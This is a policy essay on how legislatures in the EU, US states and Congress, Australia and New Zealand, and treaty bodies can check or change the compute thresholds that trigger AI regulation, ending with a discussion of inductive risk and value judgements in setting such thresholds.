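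LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed the review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Regnier had wanted work on both. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

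Outsiders can only estimate how many models are now above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Epoch AI had counted 33 by about August 2025. It reviews releases from developers known to have enough hardware, then looks for other models whose test scores match those of the weaker models known to be above the threshold. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 models to 2,007. A member of Parliament would have to start from figures like these to estimate how many developers an increase would exempt.

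The 10²⁵ threshold has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer whose model is slightly above the threshold risks these penalties if it neglects duties that would not have applied under a higher one.

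### The amendment of July 2026

Parliament and the Council recently had a chance to set a new threshold themselves, but they left Article 51 unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended dozens of provisions of the AI Act and postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Act will take full effect only in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated this October. Because the regulation was an ordinary law, members could have proposed any threshold. The Commission had wanted to keep the threshold separate from these wider reforms, as Bertuzzi had reported a year earlier.

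The regulation gave the Commission two new delegated powers under the AI Act. The Commission must use one of them by 2 August 2027 to specify where other product-safety laws already protect people well enough to limit some of the AI Act's duties. The legislators set no similar date for reviewing the compute threshold.

A deadline would have helped because a court can sometimes force the Commission to act, which a veto cannot do. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the General Court held that the Commission had broken EU law by failing to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The parent law had required a delegated act by 13 December 2013. Parliament and the Council both supported Sweden. A government that sued over the compute threshold could not point to a missed deadline and would have to prove that an update had become necessary.

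The amendment also removed a formal check on codes of practice, which describe how developers above the threshold can comply with their duties. The Commission could previously approve a code by implementing act, which gave a committee of national officials a vote. It now assesses the code without that vote, taking account of the opinion of a board of national representatives, and publishes the result.

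No draft delegated act on the threshold appears to have followed by early December 2026. If the Commission does propose an increase, the Council probably won't stop it. France and Germany have about a third of the EU's population, so they would need only one or two more governments to pass the 35% of the population that defeats an objection. Parliament could still block the increase with 361 votes. France and Germany would find it much harder to block a reduction in the Council, since they would need 18 other governments to object with them.

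### An act of Congress for every new definition

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an approval requirement in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced on 29 September 2025. Developers of "advanced" AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department could demand their code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

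The secretary of energy could propose a new definition of "advanced" by rule, but the rule would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. The proposed definition could raise or lower the compute threshold, or replace it with a test of what a system can do.

Unlike the Congressional Review Act, the bill provides no fast track for the resolution, which would therefore usually need 60 votes in the Senate. Members could just as easily pass an ordinary bill with their own threshold, though the secretary's rule would give them an expert proposal to start from. The president would also have to sign the resolution, but would rarely refuse, since the secretary serves in the president's cabinet.

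If Congress did nothing, the threshold would stay at 10²⁶ for the life of the programme, which would end after seven years unless renewed. The bill sets no minimum revenue and would cover anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a system above the threshold for commercial use. As more models passed 10²⁶, congressional inaction would gradually bring more companies under regulation, even though an approval requirement sounds like a restraint on regulators.

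The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the law's passage, then update it every year. The plan would have to include ways to keep up with improvements in algorithms, so members would at least hear regularly that the threshold was becoming outdated.

### An official who can only raise the threshold

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July 2026. It also starts at 10²⁶ operations, but adds financial thresholds for its heavier duties. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, published by the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, describes three tiers:

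| Tier | Who is covered | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model it releases |
| Large frontier developer | The same, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly independent audit |
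| Very large frontier developer | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether it controls catastrophic risks adequately |

An under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the secretary of commerce, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower any of them.

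This limit conflicts with the bill's instructions, which would require the official to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. If those improvements made models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations dangerous, the official would have to lower the compute threshold to follow the instructions, but only Congress could lower it.

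A reasonable argument for limiting the official in this way is that Congress would decide how far regulation could reach. Officials could only exempt companies, so no developer would come under the law because an unelected official had lowered the threshold. But people who worry about smaller models would need a new law to cover them, while developers could get an exemption by persuading one official.

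An increase would be a rule, so Congress could cancel it under the Congressional Review Act and restore the lower threshold. This would preserve regulation, whereas Republicans have mostly used the Act to remove it. But the president would have to sign the resolution, and the reissue bar could then block later increases.

The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the largest training runs grew 4.6-fold a year and the official waited the full two years, a threshold meant to keep pace with them could be about 45 times too low by the time the increase took effect. The financial thresholds would reduce the effect, because a small developer that passed 10²⁶ would have fewer duties than a large one.

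The bill would also give the official 180 days to set criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, which triggers a new public report. These criteria could add duties or remove them. If they were broad, a developer might have to report whenever it added a significant feature, even if the compute threshold stayed the same.

Which models a threshold covers also depends on how developers must count operations. The FRONTIER Act includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes in the total, while S. 2938 doesn't specify whether they count. Erben and colleagues report that the two standard methods of estimating training compute can differ by up to a factor of two, so a model estimated at 7 × 10²⁵ operations by one method might be estimated at 1.4 × 10²⁶ by the other. An official who chose between these methods could move some models across the threshold without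 using the power to raise it.

Neither bill appears to have become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

### Chip exports and the arms-sales model

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a veto over particular exports of advanced AI chips. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, soon after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The bill sets performance levels for the chips. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before licensing the export of chips above those levels to China or certain other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution.

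American law already treats large arms sales in much the same way. In January 2026, the committee voted 42 to 2 in favor of extending this treatment to chips. Opponents thought the bill would weaken the president's control of foreign policy, and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks endorsed this complaint. Supporters of chip exports also argue that blocking American sales helps Chinese competitors such as Huawei. The bill does not appear to have become law.

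The history of arms sales, to which the *Chadha* ruling also applies, suggests that Congress would rarely win. It has never stopped an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval. In 2019 it passed three such resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. A 30-day wait may still give members time to publicise a sale or bargain over its terms.

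Members would vote on an export, not on the performance levels that determine which exports come before them. A chipmaker could avoid the procedure by designing a chip that falls just below those levels. Nvidia did something similar when it developed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers after the United States restricted chip exports in 2022.

### California keeps the number in its statute

Only the legislature can change the thresholds in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions.

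The department must consider scientific evidence, the thresholds in federal and international rules, and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Legislators will therefore receive a technical argument for any new threshold. Unlike members of Congress voting on a disapproval, they can change the threshold before adopting it.

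This arrangement delays changes to the threshold. Most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a change based on the first report would normally apply from January 2028. If compute grows 4.6-fold a year, the largest training runs would by then use nearly five times as much as when the department wrote its advice. California's legislature had earlier passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

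The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to Trahan's office, the clause targets SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. If it passed, the power to change thresholds would largely move from state legislatures, which can raise or lower them, to a federal official who could raise them.

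The UK doesn't seem to have proposed a comparable power. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but it does not appear to have published a bill with a compute threshold. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers, so Parliament has no statutory instrument to debate if the institute changes which models it tests.

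### Thresholds outside the veto

Legislators can veto a threshold only if officials issue it in a form that the veto covers. The Commission set two thresholds in its guidelines on general-purpose AI, and Parliament and the Council had no power to object to either. Under the first, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer then has basic duties on documentation and copyright. Under the second, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for it as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

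The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A company with a model slightly above 10²³ FLOP can argue to the Commission that the model lacks the necessary range of abilities, but the Commission can also fine the company.

Arrangements in the United States are even less formal. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls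 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Members of Congress who see only the order can't tell whether officials choose which models to test using a compute threshold, a score on a test of hacking ability or their own judgement.

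The Congressional Review Act probably doesn't apply to the order itself. The 1996 Act covers rules made by agencies, and it takes its definition of an agency from the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under that definition. An agency document that set out the framework's general terms might be a rule, even though participation is voluntary. In 2017, the GAO decided that non-binding guidance to banks on risky corporate loans was a rule. A member of Congress could ask for a similar opinion on the testing framework, but the GAO would first need to know what the framework contained.

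The Act probably doesn't cover agreements with individual developers or orders about one company's models. If the government ran the whole system through such agreements and orders, Congress might have no general threshold to disapprove.

Even a successful disapproval might change little, because companies could keep submitting their models voluntarily and would have good reason to do so while the Commerce Department could still restrict their exports. A law that limited this use of export controls or required the administration to publish its test would have more effect, but the president could veto that too.

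| Law, bill or arrangement | Threshold | Who proposes a change | Who can block it | Default outcome if the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council | The new threshold takes effect after three to six months |
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP; one-third of the original compute for modifications | The Commission | Neither Parliament nor the Council; the Court of Justice can reject the interpretation | The Commission's new figure applies |
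| S. 2938 (bill) | 10²⁶ operations | The secretary of energy, by rule | Either chamber, by withholding approval, or the president, by a veto that Congress does not override | 10²⁶ remains |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue and spending | An under secretary of commerce, who may only raise the thresholds | Both chambers and the president, or both chambers overriding a veto | The increase takes effect |
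| AI OVERWATCH Act (bill) | Chip performance levels | The Commerce Department proposes an export above the levels | Both chambers and the president, or both chambers overriding a veto | The export can go ahead after 30 days |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue for further duties | The Department of Technology recommends; legislators propose a bill | Either chamber, or the governor by a veto that legislators do not override | The existing thresholds remain |
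| US voluntary testing framework | Not disclosed | The administration | Congress, by a new law; the Congressional Review Act applies only if an agency document counts as a rule | The administration's terms apply |

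## Other designs for legislative control

### Approval of every major rule

The approval clause in S. 2938 would cover a single definition. The REINS bill (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny) would extend the same requirement to every federal rule with an estimated financial impact of $100 million or more a year, as well as to rules that meet certain other criteria, according to the online reference work Ballotpedia. Congress would have 70 working days to approve a rule by joint resolution, and the president could put an urgent rule into force for 90 days without one. The House has passed versions of the bill several times since 2011, but the Senate never has.

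In the worked example, an agency under a US-style veto could lower a threshold with only the president's support. Under REINS, either chamber could keep the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP by doing nothing. But Congress would need a great deal of time to approve all the rules it wanted, and the current Congress passes few laws.

States have gone further. In May 2026 Tennessee became the eleventh state since 2010 to adopt a REINS-style law (Ballotpedia, *Tennessee Enacts REINS-style bill, the second REINS state in 2026*, 2026). The cost that triggers the requirement varies widely. Over two years, it is $3 million in South Dakota (Ballotpedia, *South Dakota enacts REINS law, first new REINS state in 2026*, 2026) and $500,000 in Kentucky (Georgia Public Policy Foundation, *How States Are Reining in Costly Regulations*).

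If a rule's cost determines whether it needs a legislative vote, tightening a compute threshold is harder than loosening it. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP might need a vote because it would cost the newly regulated developers money, while an agency could probably raise the threshold alone, whatever the risk to the public, because that would save developers money. An agency could also avoid a vote by estimating a rule's cost at just below the trigger. According to Ballotpedia, Oklahoma's 2025 law tries to prevent this by having the legislature's fiscal office check the estimates for rules that cost more than $1 million over five years.

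Oddly, the details of the default outcome can leave a rule's opponents better off doing nothing than voting against it. Ballotpedia describes state legislation under which a rule fails unless the legislature approves it. But if legislators passed a resolution against the rule, the governor could veto the resolution, and the rule would take effect unless the legislature overrode the veto.

Americans for Prosperity (2025), a group that campaigns for less regulation, credits such laws with slowing the growth of regulatory burdens and giving elected representatives a voice. There is little independent evidence, but one Wisconsin case shows how these laws can slow regulation. In December 2023 the state's Department of Natural Resources stopped work on groundwater limits for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. It expected the limits to cost more than $10 million over two years,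 and a 2017 state law required the legislature to pass a new act before the department could continue work on rules above that figure. The work stopped without any legislator having to vote against the limits or explain what was wrong with them.

### Forcing a decision in Australia and New Zealand

British ministers can defeat a motion against a negative instrument by leaving the motion undebated until the 40-day objection period ends, as Fowler showed. In Australia, the minister's instrument would be disallowed if the motion were left undebated.

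The Parliament of Australia's *Delegated legislation, scrutiny and disallowance* traces the limits on remaking disallowed regulations to a dispute over transport workers. When the Senate disallowed the government's regulations around 1931, ministers promptly made them again. In 1932 Parliament banned ministers from remaking a disallowed regulation for six months unless the chamber that had rejected it rescinded its vote. In 1937, after Maurice Blackburn, a member of the House of Representatives, pointed out how easily a government could bypass a motion to disallow, Parliament added that a regulation lapses if the motion against it is left unresolved.

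The Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance*, a guide for senators, describes the current steps. Officials must table a new instrument in each House within six sitting days of its registration. Any member then has 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to disallow all or part of it, and the House has another 15 to decide. If members have neither resolved nor withdrawn the motion by then, the instrument ceases to have effect.

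In March 1992 Senator Parer gave notice of a motion against all the regulations under a law on political broadcasts. The Senate was to consider the motion on the day the government tabled its legal advice on whether the regulations were valid. The government never tabled the advice, and the regulations lapsed.

Senators also use the deadline to bargain. The Senate committee that scrutinises delegated legislation often gives a "protective" notice of a motion to disallow an instrument while it waits for a minister to explain the instrument or promise to amend it. It withdraws the notice if the answer is good enough. The Senate has never rejected the committee's advice to disallow an instrument. However, the committee considers legality, individual rights, and whether the matter belongs in an act, rather than policy, so it would probably leave the choice between a threshold of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶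 FLOP to individual senators.

Senators gave notice of 156 disallowance motions from 2011 to 2017 (Parliament of Australia, 2018). They withdrew 69, and the Senate agreed to 28, half of them in 2014. Ministers and agencies made about 1,750 disallowable instruments a year in that period, so the Senate disallowed very roughly one in 400, more than twenty times the British rate. The deadline can't explain all of this difference, since Australian governments usually lack a Senate majority.

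Australian procedure has two other advantages for a compute threshold. Members can disallow one self-contained provision, so they could remove a number and keep the reporting duties around it. The ban on remaking a rule lasts six months, whereas the American reissue bar is permanent, so a minister could set the same figure again once larger training runs had made it reasonable. Australian courts have disagreed about when a new rule is "the same in substance" as the old one, much as American judges have about the reissue bar.

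The drawback is that an instrument's fate can remain uncertain for a long time. The three stages can take 36 sitting days, and the Senate usually sits on fewer than 70 days a year. The Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance alert 2026* (2026) lists a motion of 5 November 2025 to disallow safety regulations for naval nuclear power. The Senate postponed the motion four times that month. Most instruments apply in the meantime, so a developer might spend months complying with a threshold that is then disallowed. Parliament has also exempted many instruments from disallowance. *Bypassing democracy*, a report on these exemptions, argues that Parliament has given up part of its duty to hold ministers to account by allowing them.

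New Zealand's *Legislation Act 2019* goes further by letting the House of Representatives amend or replace secondary legislation by resolution. Members could vote for a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ instead of having to accept or reject a minister's 10²⁶. The change takes effect no sooner than 28 days after publication. A government with a secure majority would still defeat most such proposals.

The New Zealand Parliament reserved automatic disallowance for motions by members of the committee that reviews secondary legislation. If the House hasn't dealt with the motion by the end of the 21st sitting day after notice, the rule lapses. This prevents a lone member outside the committee from putting a rule at risk, but it means those members depend on the government for time to debate their motions. According to Kiwiblog's *The Regulations Review Committee* (2013), the first automatic disallowance came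 in February 2013 and removed part of a set of regulations on road user charges.

### Committee vetoes

A committee can act faster than a full chamber, and its members have time to learn a subject. Until July 2025, Wisconsin's ten-member Joint Committee for Review of Administrative Rules could pause, object to or suspend state agencies' rules without a vote in either chamber. It had blocked a rule against conversion therapy by licensed counsellors and an update of the commercial building code. This power let a majority of the committee keep an outdated technical standard in force across the state.

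Legal scholars objected to this concentration of power, arguing in a brief that an unrepresentative committee was making binding policy for everyone (State Democracy Research Initiative, *Evers v. Marklein II*, 2024). The Wisconsin Supreme Court struck the powers down in *Evers v. Marklein* (2025) for a reason closer to the one in *Chadha*. The state constitution requires both chambers to pass a measure and present it to the governor, and the committee's vetoes skipped those steps (Grosz, *Evers v. Marklein II*, 2025).

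In the Wisconsin Legislature's *JCRAR Co-Chair Neylon Issues Statement on WI Supreme Court Ruling*, Adam Neylon, the committee's Republican co-chair, complained that the court had removed a long-standing check on unelected officials. Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, then told agencies to submit rules for publication without waiting for committee review. Hamilton Consulting's *Separation of Powers and Rulemaking Dispute Continues* reports that agencies submitted 27 rules, 13 of which legislative committees had not yet reviewed.

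British super-affirmative orders answer the objection about representation by letting the full House overrule its committee. The Wisconsin powers would have been struck down even with such a provision, because a vote by one chamber, like a vote by a committee, isn't a law. The ruling doesn't prohibit committees that only advise, and its reasoning doesn't count against approval requirements that the legislature can satisfy only by passing a law.

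### Expiry dates and emergency rules

New Zealand lets ministers issue certain rules immediately but revokes them unless Parliament confirms them in an act. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee's *Confirmable Instruments* advises using this procedure sparingly, for emergency regulations and other cases that need extra scrutiny. An unconfirmed instrument lapses on 30 June of the following year if it was made in the first half of a year, or on 31 December if it was made in the second half. It can therefore last 12 to 18 months without a vote, compared with 28 or 40 days for urgent affirmative instruments in Britain.

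This timing would suit a compute threshold. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, the largest training runs would grow about five- to tenfold by the deadline, so legislators would have to vote at about the time the threshold needed revising. They would also have seen it in operation. Most Australian instruments expire after about ten years, which is far too long for a compute threshold.

Confirmation can become a formality, however. On 17 December 2025 the minister Chris Bishop opened a speech on that year's bill by counting the days to Christmas. According to Scoop's *Secondary Legislation Confirmation Bill (No 3)*, he said the bill mattered because unconfirmed legislation would lapse. Members who disliked one number would be reluctant to hold up the whole bill for it.

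A more serious problem arises if the parent law contains no threshold of its own, because developers become unregulated when the existing threshold expires. A legislature could cause this by running out of time. Drafters could instead have the previous threshold return when the current one expires. An agency that had lowered the threshold in an emergency would then have to persuade legislators to keep the lower one, and a failed vote would not end regulation.

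### Technical staff for legislators

Members can use any of these procedures without knowing whether a threshold is sensible. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give them analysis that came from neither agencies nor lobbyists. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, oversaw its work. The office produced about 750 studies before a new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995 to save money. Critics also complained that its studies took too long, often more than a year. The GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work.

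European legislatures kept their equivalents. The European Parliament has had a technology assessment panel since 1987, and the British Parliament has had its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology since 1989. The British office is known for briefings of a few pages, which a member could read well within a 40-day objection period. A research institute runs the German parliament's technology assessment office under contract.

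Some American states employ staff to examine agency rules. Wyoming's Legislative Service Office checks whether a rule stays within the agency's authority and the legislature's intent, and a law that took effect in July 2026 requires it to analyse certain rules further, according to its *Administrative rules-legislative review*. Oklahoma's fiscal staff check what rules would cost. Neither check would show whether a compute threshold covered the right models.

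Permanent staff could regularly check thresholds and warn members when one had drifted, which McCubbins and Schwartz called "police-patrol" oversight. They could estimate AI models' training compute from public information, as Epoch AI does, but they would need a legal right to see developers' records to make better estimates. Staff can't change what happens if the legislature doesn't act, though, and a legislature that dislikes their advice can close their office.

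### Numbers set by an international body

Some treaties let their members change a number without asking every national parliament to ratify the change. The Chemical Weapons Convention has annexes that list dangerous chemicals and set the quantities that companies may handle before governments must declare their plants. Ordinary amendments need ratification, but technical changes to the annexes follow a faster route under Article XV. If the convention's Executive Council recommends a change, the change binds every member unless one objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference of member states decides, so a single government cannot block the change.

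In November 2019, after the poisonings in Salisbury, England, the conference added the Novichok nerve agents to the most restricted list. The change took effect in June 2020. Seven months is fast for a treaty change, but the largest AI training runs would more than double in size in that time.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allows similar "adjustments". Its members adopt an adjustment by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, and it then binds all of them. In 1997 they adjusted the protocol to require developed countries to stop producing and using the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, with exemptions for critical uses.

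Congress still controlled how adjustments to the Montreal Protocol applied in American law. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) explains that the Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include adjustments. But when Congress told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide, it required a schedule no stricter than the protocol's "as in effect on October 21, 1998". Congress had accepted the existing international deadline but did not let any later, stricter one apply automatically.

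The lawsuit concerned the exemptions. In 2004 the protocol's members agreed that the United States needed 8,942 tonnes of methyl bromide for critical uses in 2005. They allowed 7,659 tonnes of new production and expected existing stocks to supply the rest. They decided that governments should permit new production only if stocks were insufficient. The EPA authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the country's entire critical-use allowance.

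The court ruled for the EPA without deciding whether the agency had followed the 2004 decision. Judge Raymond Randolph held that the members' decisions were political commitments, not law that American courts could enforce. If they were law, he reasoned, Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent, and either would raise serious constitutional problems. He compared the case to a treaty on saving fuel whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, and said nobody would regard that limit as American law.

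Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, noted that other commentators had paid a lot of attention to the constitutional passage. The holding is narrower than that passage. Both sides agreed that the decisions were not adjustments, so the court didn't decide whether Congress can make future adjustments binding in advance. Judge Harry Edwards, concurring, stressed that the protocol contained only an agreement to agree on the exemptions. An AI treaty that stated a threshold and a procedure for changing it would be a harder case, particularly if Congress had told an agency to follow the current figure.

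*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. A technical body would propose changes to these limits. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee that body, and each council member could veto a change.

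In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues want this speed because better algorithms could make smaller training runs dangerous. They also argue that requiring agreement between council members protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. The same requirement would let either government keep a limit that had become too lenient.

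A national parliament would have the most control before its country joined. It could refuse to ratify, if its constitution requires ratification, or refuse to pass the domestic laws that enforce the limits. After joining, countries without a seat on the council could recommend amendments but not vote on them. The council could amend even the main text by agreement among its members.

The United States would have a veto on the council, which would put Congress in a better position than most parliaments, although the president's officials would presumably cast that veto. Congress could copy the methyl bromide law and adopt only the thresholds in force on a given date. *NRDC v. EPA* suggests that American courts would not enforce a later threshold that Congress had never accepted. The country could still be in breach of the treaty, and the draft allows sanctions for a breach and, as a last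 resort, military action to stop dangerous AI development.

Withdrawing from the treaty would also be difficult. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it would still face action if it then pursued superintelligence. Legislators who wanted a say over each threshold would do better to instruct their government before it voted, as Denmark's parliament does with ministers who negotiate EU laws. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

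### Speed, information and reversibility

| Design | When a new number applies | Default outcome | Information available | How to reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINS-style approval | After the vote, except in emergencies | The old number stays | Cost estimates, which legislative staff check in some states | A new rule, which may itself need approval |
| Australian disallowance | Usually at once | The rule stands if nobody objects, but lapses if the House leaves a motion undecided | Committee reports and ministers' replies | The minister can remake a disallowed rule after six months |
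| Wisconsin's committee veto, until 2025 | After committee review | The rule proceeds | A specialised committee's own inquiries | The committee could drop its objection |
| New Zealand confirmation | At once | The rule lapses after 12 to 18 months | Experience of the rule in operation | A mistaken number lapses without a vote against it |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Months after the international vote | The number binds the country, but domestic law may differ | The treaty's expert panels | Another international vote |
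| MIRI's draft treaty | At once in an emergency | An emergency change lapses after 30 days without the council's approval | Tests by the technical body | Agreement between the United States and China |

Adding technical staff would give legislators better information under every design in the table without slowing any of them, provided the staff were already following the subject when a proposal arrived.

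The confirmation and emergency procedures are the only ones here that combine an immediate change with a compulsory later vote. They would help most when an agency needed to lower a threshold quickly, for example because a new training method had made smaller models dangerous. They are riskier when an agency raises a threshold. If a temporary increase exempted a developer for a year and the developer published its model's weights, restoring the old threshold would not recall the copies. A drafter could limit this risk by letting reductions take effect at once and making increases wait for approval, the reverse of the one-way power in the FRONTIER Act.

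## Do these checks make a threshold legitimate or politicise it?

Elected members have a better claim to settle some parts of a threshold than other parts. Experts can estimate how likely an AI model is to cause harm, but they can't determine by measurement how much a society should spend to avoid that harm, or who should pay.

### What experts can estimate

Suppose a model would cause harm valued at L with probability p, and regulating it would cost c and prevent the harm. Regulation is worthwhile when the expected harm, p × L, exceeds c, or equivalently when p exceeds c/L. As an illustration, suppose regulating a model costs $10 million and experts expect the probability of a serious accident to rise tenfold with each tenfold increase in training compute.

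| Training compute (FLOP) | Experts' estimate of p | Expected harm if L is $10 billion | Expected harm if L is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 10²⁶ | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
| 10²⁷ | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |

Legislators who value the harm from the accident at $10 billion should regulate models above 10²⁷ FLOP, where p passes 1 in 1,000, while those who value it at $1 trillion should start at 10²⁵, where p passes 1 in 100,000. The two groups can accept the same evidence and still set thresholds that differ by a factor of 100. A tenfold increase in p would lower the threshold by the same amount as a tenfold increase in L, so nobody can tell from the threshold alone whether the people who set it consider an accident worse or more likely.

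Part of L is factual. Engineers can estimate how long a cyberattack would keep hospitals offline, but adding the deaths to the lost revenue requires putting a price on a life. The cost c includes products that arrive late or never, and people disagree about what those are worth. The formula also adds everyone's gains and losses together, although the developer takes the profit and strangers bear much of the risk. A legislator who gives harm to those strangers twice the weight would halve the threshold. The threshold should double if regulation prevented only half the harm, and experts can investigate how much harm it would prevent.

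Research on AI risk has made more progress on p than on the rest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that methods for deciding whether a model's overall risk is acceptable are underdeveloped. Researchers haven't settled, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Leading companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger precautions, and they often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents call for. Choosing a safety margin means choosing which mistake to prefer. If a regulator multiplied every p in the table by ten to be safe, the threshold would fall by a factor of ten.

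### Whether scientists can leave values to others

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid such choices even in their own work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

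Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do with them. A doctor vaccinating a child and a vet vaccinating a monkey need different degrees of certainty that the vaccine is safe, so a scientist who simply declared it safe could not serve both.

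Jeffrey's division of labour would suit a compute threshold. An agency could publish a table like the one above and let legislators choose the row. The CFPB came fairly close to this when it published estimates of how many companies each of five possible payment-app thresholds would cover, but the estimates didn't include how much harm each would prevent.

Rudner had already answered an earlier version of Jeffrey's objection. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and must have found the evidence for that good enough. The scientist could avoid this by reporting a range of probabilities instead, but someone would still have to decide how wide to make the range.

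The more practical difficulty is that scientists make value judgements before anybody calculates a probability. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), illustrates this with experiments on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so researchers must decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as an effect. A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors. Douglas finds similar choices in how scientists classify their data and interpret their results, and notes that policymakers never see many of them.

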